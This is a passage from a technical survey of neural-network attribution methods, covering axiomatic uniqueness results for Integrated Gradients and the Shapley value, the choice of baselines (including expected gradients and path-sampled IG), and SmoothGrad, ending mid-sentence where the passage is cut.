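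In 2017 the main objections to the Shapley value were practical. Even a single ordering of the features takes one run of the network per feature, which for an image means thousands of runs, far more than IG usually needs. The Shapley value also runs the network on stranger inputs. Between a black image and a photograph, IG uses darker copies of the photograph, while the Shapley value uses images in which some pixels are black and the others have their original values. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such images, which resemble nothing in the training data, could distort the attributions, but they did not test this. IG, however, needs gradients, so it cannot explain models such as ensembles of decision trees.

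### Paths that turn back

Lundstrom and colleagues found in 2022 that Friedman's theorem does not support the claim about path methods. Friedman was writing about costs, so he assumed that the cost never falls when somebody demands more and that nobody's share of it is negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, because a feature can lower a score, and completeness then requires negative attributions.

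Without these assumptions the claim is false. One example is the product x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 0) and a path along the sides of the unit square from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1) and finally to (1, 0). On the first leg, x₂ rises but the output does not change because x₁ is zero. On the second, x₁ rises from 0 to 1 while x₂ equals 1, so the output rises by 1 and x₁ gets an attribution of 1. On the third, x₂ falls back to 0 and the output falls by 1, so x₂ gets −1. The two attributions add up to the correct total of zero.

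This method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, but it is not an average of monotone path methods, in which each feature moves in one direction only. The function never decreases on the unit square, so monotone paths from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and averages over them give only zero or positive attributions. Friedman's theorem covers only averages over monotone paths. The 2017 paper mentions in passing that its paths are monotone but leaves the condition out of the formal definition.

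Paths that turn back can give absurd results without breaking any of the four axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues consider a path that runs clockwise around the unit square n times before going straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For the product x₁x₂, this path gives x₁ an attribution of n + ½ and x₂ one of ½ − n. A hundred circuits give 100.5 and −99.5, which still sum to 1. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths, monotone or not.

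They also corrected the smaller claim that completeness implies sensitivity (a). The argument in the 2017 paper is that if only one feature differs from the baseline, completeness gives that feature the whole difference in the output. This assumes that the unchanged features get zero attribution, which is true for monotone paths, because unchanged features stay constant on them, but can fail for other paths. For example, the function x₁(1 − x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 0), where only x₁ differs. On the path along the same three sides of the square, x₁ changes while x₂ equals 1, when x₁ has no effect, and the output rises only afterwards, as x₂ returns to 0. So x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. The July 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey still lists the implication without restricting it to monotone paths.

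The same reliance on cost-sharing theorems undermined two uniqueness claims from 2020, one by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, who proposed a path based on blurring, and one by Sundararajan and Najmi, who tried to split any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted the splitting step with a method for a single feature that assigns it F(x′) − F(x), which is the right amount with the wrong sign. This method satisfies the two axioms that the step uses, but it assigns a negative cost share when the cost increases.

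### Curved paths that preserve symmetry

Lerma and Lucas had criticised the other half of the argument a year earlier. Symmetry preservation restricts the path only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, so a method can take the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Their example adds a bend whose size depends on how far apart the two features' values are. They state that this path is monotone. It is not always monotone (from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ first drops below zero), but their argument does not require it to be.

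Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a cleaner example, for features between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

If two features change by the same amount, they change at the same rate and the path is straight. From (0, 0) to (1, ½), however, x₂ covers most of its distance early. For the product x₁x₂, this path attributes 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, whereas IG attributes 0.25 to each. The curve is monotone and the method preserves symmetry, so IG is not the only path method that preserves symmetry. Kapishnikov and colleagues make a related point in defending Guided IG, which uses its own path. They argue that a path preserves symmetry if symmetric features have equal values all along it.

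Lerma and Lucas called their example artificial and did not recommend such curves. They thought that giving up the straight line, the simplest path that works, would need a justification. They also repaired the 2017 proof of completeness, which fails for paths that run along a kink and for functions such as Cantor's staircase. The staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero at almost every point, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Completeness holds if changes in the output never exceed a fixed multiple of changes in the input, which excludes the staircase, and if the function is differentiable at almost every point of the path, which excludes paths along a kink.

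### Repairing the argument

Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, to rule out paths that turn back. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls while the features move from their baseline values towards their actual values, in any order and at any speeds. The path around three sides of the square breaks this axiom because it gives x₂ an attribution of −1 for a function that only rises.

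With this addition, a version of the 2017 claim can be proved. For smooth functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The proof shifts and reflects the features so that the baseline is zero and every feature increases on the way to the input. It then adds a linear function steep enough to make the sum increase in every feature. This is possible because a smooth function has bounded slopes on a bounded region. Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and the linear part can then be subtracted because the method is linear. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max units as long as the paths do not run along kinks.

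The new axiom is plausible for input features, but it excludes paths that turn back. Such paths arise when researchers attribute a prediction to neurons inside a network, because a neuron's activity may rise and fall as the input moves along the straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that these paths can be useful.

The theorem leaves a large family of methods, including the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved four results that narrow the choice to IG. They posted the results in 2023 and published them in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

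| Distinguishing idea | Methods considered | Axioms used |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| Proportionality | All methods that compare an input with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| Symmetric monotonicity | All methods that compare an input with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity; for networks with ReLUs, also non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that does not need derivatives |
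| Products of powers | All methods that compare an input with a baseline, for functions that equal their Taylor series | A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that attributions do not depend on units. If a developer converts a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model accordingly, the temperature's attribution should stay the same. The curved path above violates this axiom. Doubling the scale of x₂, so that it runs from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to ½, makes the path straight and changes the attributions from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each. For single paths, the axiom fixes one shape for all inputs and baselines. Any features that change can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where symmetry forces the path onto the diagonal. Scaling back turns the diagonal into the straight line from baseline to input. Lundstrom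 and Razaviyayn also tried strengthening the symmetry axiom to cover features with unequal values, but curved paths could satisfy that version too.

Proportionality requires that when a function depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. For the cube of a sum, IG's attributions of 180 and 36 satisfy this, but the Shapley value's 170 and 46 do not. The axiom comes from problems such as dividing the return on a pooled investment, where every dollar contributes equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks more sensible there than in machine learning.

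Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions per unit, meaning a feature's attribution divided by its change from the baseline. If one model responds to feature i no more strongly than another model responds to feature j, everywhere between the baseline and the input, then feature i's attribution per unit must be no larger than feature j's. A feature that stays at its baseline value gets zero attribution. H. Peyton Young used this principle for cost sharing in 1985. In the cube of a sum, the output responds equally to both features everywhere, so their attributions per unit must be equal. IG gives both features 36 per unit, while the Shapley value gives 34 to x₁ and 46 to x₂.

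The last result assumes that the features in a product of powers share the credit in proportion to their exponents, as they do under IG. It also assumes that as a Taylor series approaches a function, the attributions for the series approach those for the function. A Taylor series is a sum of products of powers, so the rule for those products determines the function's attributions. This result covers networks with ReLUs only indirectly, through the smoothed versions described earlier.

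The forum post *Interpretability* sketches another uniqueness argument, for attributions between the layers of a network. The argument also starts from Friedman's theorem, and it requires attributions to be consistent when the coordinates change.

### What uniqueness is worth

A uniqueness theorem is persuasive only if its axioms are harder to reject than the method. Completeness, dummy and linearity have wide support, but many methods satisfy them. In each of the four results, at least one narrower condition excludes the Shapley value.

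When the axioms are symmetry and affine scale invariance, that condition is the restriction to a single path, because the Shapley value satisfies both axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction on computational grounds. This is a good reason to use IG, but it doesn't show whether IG's attributions for the minimum of two numbers are more accurate than the Shapley value's. The rule for products of powers comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it prescribes IG's attributions for a class of functions. Symmetric monotonicity seems to deserve the most weight, because it applies to all methods with a baseline and does not mention paths or prescribe particular numbers. Still, someone who prefers the Shapley value's even split need not accept it.

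Sundararajan and Najmi single out the Shapley value with a fixed baseline by replacing proportionality with demand monotonicity. This axiom requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. IG violates it when the function is the minimum of two numbers. With x₂ fixed at 1 and a zero baseline, IG attributes 0.9 to x₁ when x₁ is 0.9, but 0 when x₁ is 1.1, because x₂ is then the smaller input. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.45 to 0.5 over the same change. Neither method can satisfy both demand monotonicity and proportionality on these examples, so a user choosing between them has to give up one property.

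Sundararajan and Najmi made a broader criticism of uniqueness claims, aimed mainly at the Shapley value. Shapley's theorem requires a number v(S) for every group S of participants. A model does not supply these numbers, and researchers have defined them in several ways: by setting the features outside S to baseline values, by averaging over random baselines, or by averaging the model's output over data points that match the input on the features in S. Each definition has its own unique Shapley value, and these values differ so much that Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless" for choosing among the definitions.

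An axiom such as dummy can also hold for v but fail for the model. Suppose a model computes y² and ignores x, and the data consist of a rare point (5, 5) and two common points, (1, 1) and (1, 2), where the first number is x. At (5, 5), the model's output exceeds its average of about 2.5 by 22.5. Averaging over matching data points gives half of this excess, 11.25, to x, because knowing that x = 5 already reveals that y = 5. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model trained on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of ten features, yet this version of the Shapley value gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. An auditor checking for a forbidden feature would wrongly conclude from such attributions that the model uses it. IG avoids this problem because it applies its axioms to the model itself, as does the Shapley value with a fixed baseline.

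The 2017 SHAP paper claims that three conditions are enough to single out its method and that symmetry is redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a method that always adds the features in one fixed order. This method meets all three conditions, but for the product of three features that all equal 1, it assigns the entire attribution to the last feature added. The missing condition is easy to overlook, and Sarpong and Commey repeated the original claim in 2026.

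Sarpong and Commey argue that IG is a natural choice among path methods because several sets of axioms lead to the same formula, but that it still rests on assumptions because each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. They are right about the class of methods, since all four results consider only methods that explain a prediction by comparing the input with a baseline. However, only the result based on symmetry assumes a path, and the other three derive the straight line from their axioms.

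Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist. Friedman and Hervé Moulin showed in 1999 that no cost-sharing rule has all the desirable properties, and the same may be true of attribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest reading the more specific axioms as descriptions of when IG is the right tool. For example, if a model effectively adds up interchangeable quantities, it is reasonable to require proportionality, which favours IG over the Shapley value.

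None of these axioms determines the baseline, which the user chooses. Sarpong and Commey give the example of x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where IG assigns ½ to each feature with baseline (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ with baseline (1, 0). Both attributions satisfy every axiom.

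## Choosing the baseline

The baseline stands in for absent features because most models cannot run with an input missing. The attributions explain the difference between the model's score for the actual input and its score at the baseline, so they depend on which baseline is chosen. An impossibility theorem from 2024 builds on this dependence.

### One prediction, four questions

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) demonstrated this with climate simulations in *Carefully choose the baseline*. Their small network takes a map of yearly temperature at 10,512 points, drawn from one of 80 simulations of the same climate, and estimates that year's global temperature averaged over all the simulations. To do this, it has to ignore natural variation between them. For one map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4 °C, and the researchers explained this prediction with four baselines.

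| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
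| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With the zero baseline, the attributions show that the heat of the tropics and subtropics keeps the Earth well above freezing. The Himalayas hardly matter in that comparison, but they are among the most important regions when the baseline is 1850–1880. Zero is the common default, but someone studying global warming needs the 1850–1880 baseline. DeepSHAP gave almost the same maps as IG for every baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered far more here than the choice of method.

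Even a linear model's attributions, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), depend on the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues warn against comparing IG with a nonzero baseline to gradient times input or layer-wise relevance propagation, which have a zero baseline built in. Changing the baseline changes the question being asked, so a researcher who makes this comparison may wrongly attribute the difference in results to the methods.

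### The advice of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero but added that a low score is not enough. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" down to zero. If this adversarial image were the baseline, the attributions for a photograph of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope and the artificial change. The baseline should therefore also carry no signal. A black image and an image of random noise both meet this condition, but the researchers thought black might show edges more cleanly. For text, they used a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding.

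These recommendations can conflict. Mamalakis and colleagues interpret "no signal" to mean that the classifier considers every class equally likely. Each class then scores 0.001 if there are 1,000 classes, which is close to zero, but 0.5 if there are only two. The developer of a yes/no classifier can either explain the difference from 0.5 or pick a baseline that scores near zero, for which the model gives the other answer a score near one.

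### The black beetle

Because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero attribution, however strongly the model responds to it. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows this effect on a photograph of a black beetle. With a black baseline, the attribution falls on bright pixels in the background, while the centre of the beetle gets almost none.

This follows from what a baseline is for, since a missing feature should get no credit. The trouble is that black represents missing information in the baseline but is also the colour of the beetle. Take a detector with two pixels, one for the background (x₁) and one for the beetle (x₂), that responds to the contrast between them:

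$$F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

If 0 is black and 1 is white, a white background with a black beetle is the input (1, 0), and its score is 1. The background gets all the credit when the baseline is the black image (0, 0), because only the background changes along the path. With the white image (1, 1) as the baseline, only the beetle changes, so it gets all the credit. Both baselines have a score of zero and contain no object, so the 2017 advice gives no reason to prefer either. The example also counts against Mamalakis and colleagues' view that a single uninformative baseline should suffice for classification.

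Kapishnikov and colleagues combine the two baselines by computing IG once from black and once from white. Each path weights a pixel by its distance from the baseline, which is x from black and 1 − x from white for a pixel with brightness x, so the two weights always add up to 1. The researchers conclude that all pixels have an equal chance of receiving credit. In the two-pixel detector, averaging the two results gives ½ to the beetle and ½ to the background, which seems reasonable.

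However, the distances add up to 1 only if one ignores their signs. The average attribution is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[x_i\,\bar g_i^{\text{black}} - (1 - x_i)\,\bar g_i^{\text{white}}\bigr],$$

where each ḡ is the average gradient on the path from that baseline. If the two average gradients are equal, as they are in a linear model, this becomes ḡᵢ(xᵢ − ½), the attribution with a mid-grey baseline. A grey beetle on a white background, (1, ½), shows the result. It gets −½ from the black baseline and +½ from the white one, so its average is zero, and the background gets the whole score of ½. In a deep network the two gradients usually differ and the terms need not cancel, but equal distances do not guarantee equal treatment.

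### Blur, noise and the farthest image

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares further baselines on Inception-v4. With a black baseline, the attribution map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other constant colour has the same problem with objects of that colour.

One way to avoid the problem is to use the valid image farthest from the photograph as the baseline. Dark pixels get a white baseline and bright pixels a black one, so every pixel differs from its baseline by at least half the range. But this baseline is a high-contrast negative of the photograph and contains much information about it, so it does not represent absence.

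A blurred copy of the image is closer to what people mean by missing information, but as a baseline it favours fine detail. Blurring hardly changes pixels in smooth areas, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is close to zero there, and the map emphasises edges and texture even if the model relies on a large patch of uniform colour. Blur IG later used progressive blurring as the integration path.

A uniform baseline draws each pixel independently from the whole valid range, so it isn't biased towards any one colour. Some of the drawn values happen to lie close to the photograph's, and those pixels get little credit, which leaves random speckles in the map. Kapishnikov and colleagues add that the map changes with each run. Averaging over several draws reduces both problems, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of draws.

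A Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the photograph. Some pixels can still match the original by chance, and with little noise the baseline still shows the object. The noise also raises each pixel as often as it lowers it, so averaging over many such baselines brings every attribution in a linear model to zero, apart from the effect of clipping values to the valid range. With a nonlinear network, the result resembles SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that independent noise ignores the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels in real photographs.

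### Expected gradients

Training images have realistic correlations and are usually already available. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average IG over baselines drawn from the training data, D, and call the result expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

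𝔼 denotes the average over random training examples x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. To estimate it, a program draws one x′ and one α, computes the gradient at the blend x′ + α(x − x′) and multiplies it by x − x′. It repeats this k times and averages the results. Computing a full 50-step integral for each of 100 baselines would take 5,000 gradients, while 100 draws take only 100 gradients. But the estimate is noisier, and Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with the same number of gradients, its attributions sum to a value further from the required total than those of ordinary IG.

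Expected gradients can give credit to a black pixel, because the method uses training images as baselines and most of them are not black at that position. Sturmfels and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by adding a patch to the top-left corner of each image, with brightness set by the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images reached over 99% accuracy, and removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector traced the digit and produced a more convincing picture, but that picture contained no information about the network. With a black baseline, IG could not have marked the patch on any image of a 0, because the patch is black there.

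Using training images as baselines has drawbacks too. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. Sturmfels and colleagues note that this approach replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution. The points between the baseline and the input are also unrealistic, because they blend two unrelated photographs.

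### The axioms for many baselines

When a method uses a distribution of baselines, some axioms need new wording. Lundstrom and colleagues found that implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and affine scale invariance carry over directly, and that averaging IG over baselines satisfies all four. Completeness becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[F(x')\bigr],$$

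so the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over the baselines. For a model that predicts the risk of death, they explain why a patient's risk differs from the average patient's.

With several baselines, sensitivity (a) applies when they all match the input except in one feature. That feature must get a non-zero attribution if the average output at the baselines differs from the output at the input. Non-decreasing positivity requires that no attribution be negative if the function never decreases on the way from any baseline to the input.

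Expected gradients can violate symmetry by giving different attributions to two features with the same role and the same value. This happens when the features are distributed differently in the training data. For F = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), if x₁ averages 0 in the data and x₂ averages ½, the attributions are 1 and ½. Erion and colleagues state that symmetry holds without adding a condition on the data. Lundstrom and colleagues require that the two features be exchangeable in the baselines, which means that swapping them leaves the distribution unchanged.

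### Attributions as a training penalty

Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients mainly for use during training. Developers can add a term to the training loss that penalises attributions that conflict with what they know about how the model should use its inputs. Earlier researchers had penalised plain gradients, which saturation can make misleading, or IG, which could make training up to 30 times slower. With expected gradients, a single draw per example is enough, because the errors average out over many training steps. The baselines can come from the same batch, so the program doesn't need to load extra data.

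One network was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with a penalty for differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. It was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary network on test images with heavy added noise, but its accuracy on clean images was 85% rather than 93%. A weaker penalty lowered accuracy on clean images by at most about one percentage point, but improved robustness only modestly.

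The other applications did not require this sacrifice. One model used gene activity to predict how cancer cells from 218 leukaemia patients would respond to 145 drugs. Erion and colleagues penalised differences in attribution between genes known to interact, which improved predictions for new patients. The improvement disappeared when they scrambled the network of gene interactions, so it came from the biological knowledge and not merely from having a penalty. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not help significantly.

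In the last application, a network predicted whether people would be alive ten years after a health survey. It had only 100 training examples, and the penalty encouraged it to concentrate its attributions on a few features. Over 200 repetitions with different samples, networks trained with this penalty predicted more accurately and used fewer features than those trained with the competing penalties.

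These results show that expected gradients is a useful quantity to control during training, but not that it explains a finished model correctly. To test that, Erion and colleagues used 18 scores on synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients beat IG on 17 of them, but mostly by small margins, such as 3.731 against 3.667. They report a p-value of 0.00007 for this result, which overstates the evidence because they treated the scores as independent, although many measure nearly the same thing.

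### Measured effects on images

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared baselines using the softmax information curve (SIC), which measures how fast a model's confidence returns as the highlighted parts of a blurred image are sharpened. They also measured localisation, which is how well the attributions pick out the pixels people had marked as the object. Their 2021 paper on Guided IG repeated the localisation test on more models, including one that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. All the scores below are for ordinary IG, and higher is better.

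| Test | Black | Black and white | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC, ResNet50 | 0.515 | 0.575 | 0.623 (four images) |
| SIC, Inception | 0.530 | 0.601 | 0.595 (four images) |
| Localisation, ImageNet (2019) | 0.710 | 0.729 | 0.709 (four images) |
| Localisation, ImageNet with Inception-v2 (2021) | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 (two images) |
| Localisation, Open Images with ResNet (2021) | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 (two images) |
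| Localisation, retinal model (2021) | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 (two images) |

The differences are large enough to affect comparisons between methods. On ResNet50, plain gradients scored 0.521 and a random ranking of pixels scored 0.445. IG did slightly worse than plain gradients when it used a black baseline, but clearly better when it used four random baselines. Testing IG with only a black baseline may therefore underestimate its performance.

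Part of the gain may come from averaging, which reduces noise whatever the baselines are. Averaging can't explain all of it, because a pair of random images did better than a black image paired with a white one on two of the 2021 tests.

On the retinal model the order reversed, and with two random baselines IG fell below plain gradients, which scored 0.801. This is possibly because these photographs show a lit disc on a black surround. A black baseline gives the surround zero attribution, as it should, whereas a noise or white baseline allows it to receive credit. The paper does not test this explanation, and the sample had only 165 images. Still, the result suggests that a baseline that works for ordinary photographs may not work for medical images.

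Sturmfels and colleagues compared a wider range of baselines by erasing the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images. Training images and uniform noise did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when they erased pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favours baselines that resemble the way it removes information. In another test, they erased a box around the centre of each map's attributions. All the baselines scored about the same, only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. They did not name a best baseline. They gave every method 500 samples, although baselines averaged over a distribution need more samples than constant ones.

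### Text, tables and physical systems

A zero embedding does not correspond to any word, whereas a black image is at least a possible photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the zero embedding still works as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a zero vector represents complete unimportance. For the translation system, they set all the word embeddings to zero but kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence. They did not compare this choice with other text baselines, so the case for it rests on their argument and on attributions that looked sensible.

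In tabular data, zero is often a meaningful value. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A baseline of zero then represents a fatal condition instead of a missing measurement. If a patient's reading were zero, blood sugar would get no attribution, although it would be the main reason for the predicted risk.

Using the average of each column avoids such extremes, but the resulting baseline may not describe a possible patient. For example, its value for smoking could be 0.4 when every real patient has either 0 or 1. If the baselines are rows from the training data, each one is a real patient, and the user can select rows that fit the question. A doctor who wants to know why a patient's risk is high for their age could use only patients of that age as baselines.

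Averages cause a similar problem in physical systems. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), Higgs, Jones and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos. Over time, the system's state traces a shape like a butterfly's two wings. The point where all three variables are zero lies off this shape, so with a zero baseline the attributions explain departures from a state that the system never visits. Developers commonly rescale each variable to have an average of zero, which makes the zero baseline the average state. That state may never occur either, because the average of positions on the two wings can lie in the gap between them.

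Higgs and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline to suit the purpose, such as the normal weather for the date, another forecast or another simulation from the same set. Each is easier to interpret than zero. But the straight line between two realistic states can pass through physically impossible ones, where the network's gradients may be unreliable.

### Recent proposals

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep one starting baseline x′ but average IG over baselines placed at random along the line from x′ to the input. A baseline at position s uses only the gradients between s and the input. The gradient at position α therefore counts only if s is smaller than α, and its weight in the average is the probability of this, G(α):

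$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

If s is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, G(α) = α. A program can compute this weighted integral without random sampling, using the same amount of computation as IG. The attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output along the path, instead of F(x) − F(x′).

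Kamalov and colleagues prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance caused by random noise in the gradients to one third, assuming that the noise at different points is independent. They confirm this on three simple functions of three variables with artificial noise, but not on a trained network. The reduction overstates the benefit, because the weights also shrink the attributions. For a linear function, the attributions fall to half their former size. Halving IG would cut the variance to a quarter, so a variance of one third means that the noise has increased relative to the attributions.

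For many image classifiers, path-sampled IG also gives more weight to the wrong end of the path, the one near the input. Their scores rise mostly near the baseline, and Miglani and colleagues found in 2020 that the flat part near the input gives noisier maps. In the saturated network from earlier, path-sampled IG gives x an attribution of ¼ instead of 1. The method also doesn't solve the black beetle problem. If the starting baseline is black, a black pixel still gets zero because its attribution is multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

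Weighted integrated gradients, a 2025 method described by Kamalov and colleagues, uses several baselines and weights each one by a measure of its fitness. This can reduce the influence of a poor baseline, but the user then has to decide what counts as fitness.

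## Reducing noise: averaging with SmoothGrad and summing over regions with XRAI

Even with a well-chosen baseline, the IG map of a photograph usually looks speckled. Bright dots are scattered over the object and the background, next to pixels of almost the same colour that receive no attribution. To reduce this noise, Google researchers proposed SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, and XRAI, which sums attributions within regions. Both make maps easier to read but discard fine detail, and researchers disagree about how much of that detail is real.

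### Why gradient maps look speckled

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two explanations for the scattered pixels. The pixels may really be central to the network's decision, or the gradient at a single point may be a poor guide because it fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. To look for such fluctuations, they moved an image a small step in a random direction, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly. Yet the partial derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed considerably along the way, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. This is unsurprising because a ReLU network has kinks and ordinary training does not make its derivatives vary smoothly.

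Part of the speckle comes from the architecture. Many image classifiers shrink the image in stages by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Backpropagation sends the gradient only to the position of that value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found that the fine-grained part of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step of a ResNet50, trained or untrained, so this part of the speckle can't reflect anything the network learned about photographs. When they filtered the finest detail out of the gradient, it still predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as before.

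*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the speckle reflects the network's reliance on abrupt changes in its input. Among networks that differed only in how far the kink in the ReLU was rounded off, those with sharper kinks produced more speckled maps. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a derivative describes exactly what a tiny change to a pixel would do, and that effect can vary erratically without revealing much about larger changes.

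### How SmoothGrad works

SmoothGrad adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel, computes the gradient at the noisy image, repeats this n times with fresh noise and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The user chooses the noise level σ and the number of samples n. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values, which is about 25 to 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The best level varies from image to image. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples.

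Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by eye. On 200 random images, it gave more coherent maps than plain gradients or IG, meaning that the highlights fell on the object rather than its surroundings. It helped most when the object stood against a uniform background. By this criterion, a correct map of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would score badly. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell in advance whether the speckle they were removing reflected what the network used to make its decision.

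Their maps also depend on how the software displays the gradient values. A dark ball on a bright background can have negative gradients, and a bright ball on a dark background can have positive ones, so for photographs they showed absolute values. They also capped the values at the 99th percentile, because otherwise a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black.

### The gradient of a smoothed function

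Let F_σ be a smoothed version of the model, whose output at x is the model's average output over noisy copies of x. Under mild conditions one can exchange the derivative and the average:

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[F(x+\varepsilon)\bigr], \qquad \nabla F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[\nabla F(x+\varepsilon)\bigr].$$

SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of F_σ. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* that the estimate converges to this gradient as the number of samples grows. Taking more samples reduces the randomness of the estimate, and σ determines how smooth F_σ is.

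Sarpong and Commey point out that this reading holds only if the program averages signed gradients. If a derivative flips between +10 and −10 over tiny distances, the signed average is close to 0, but the average of the absolute values is 10. Taking absolute values first therefore preserves fluctuations that should cancel, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

SmoothGrad uses only the function's gradients, so it satisfies implementation invariance and the dummy axiom. The signed version also satisfies linearity. However, SmoothGrad is not complete, because for a linear model it returns the coefficients regardless of the feature values.

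SmoothGrad can also break sensitivity (a). The function f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 1. At the peak, half the noisy copies have slope 1 and half have slope −1, so the expected attribution is 0 even though x accounts for the whole rise. SmoothGrad also does little about saturation. In the saturated network from earlier, the slope at x = 2 is zero unless the noise pushes x below 1. With σ = 0.5 this happens in 2.3% of samples, so SmoothGrad returns 0.023.

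Smilkov and colleagues therefore also applied the averaging to other methods, including IG. For each noisy copy, the IG attributions add up to F(x + ε) − F(x′), so the averaged attributions add up to F_σ(x) − F(x′). The combination is complete for the smoothed score at the input, but not for F(x), the score the user wanted to explain. It also takes a lot of computation, since 50 copies with 200 steps each require 10,000 gradients.

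The noise level can change which feature comes first. Take

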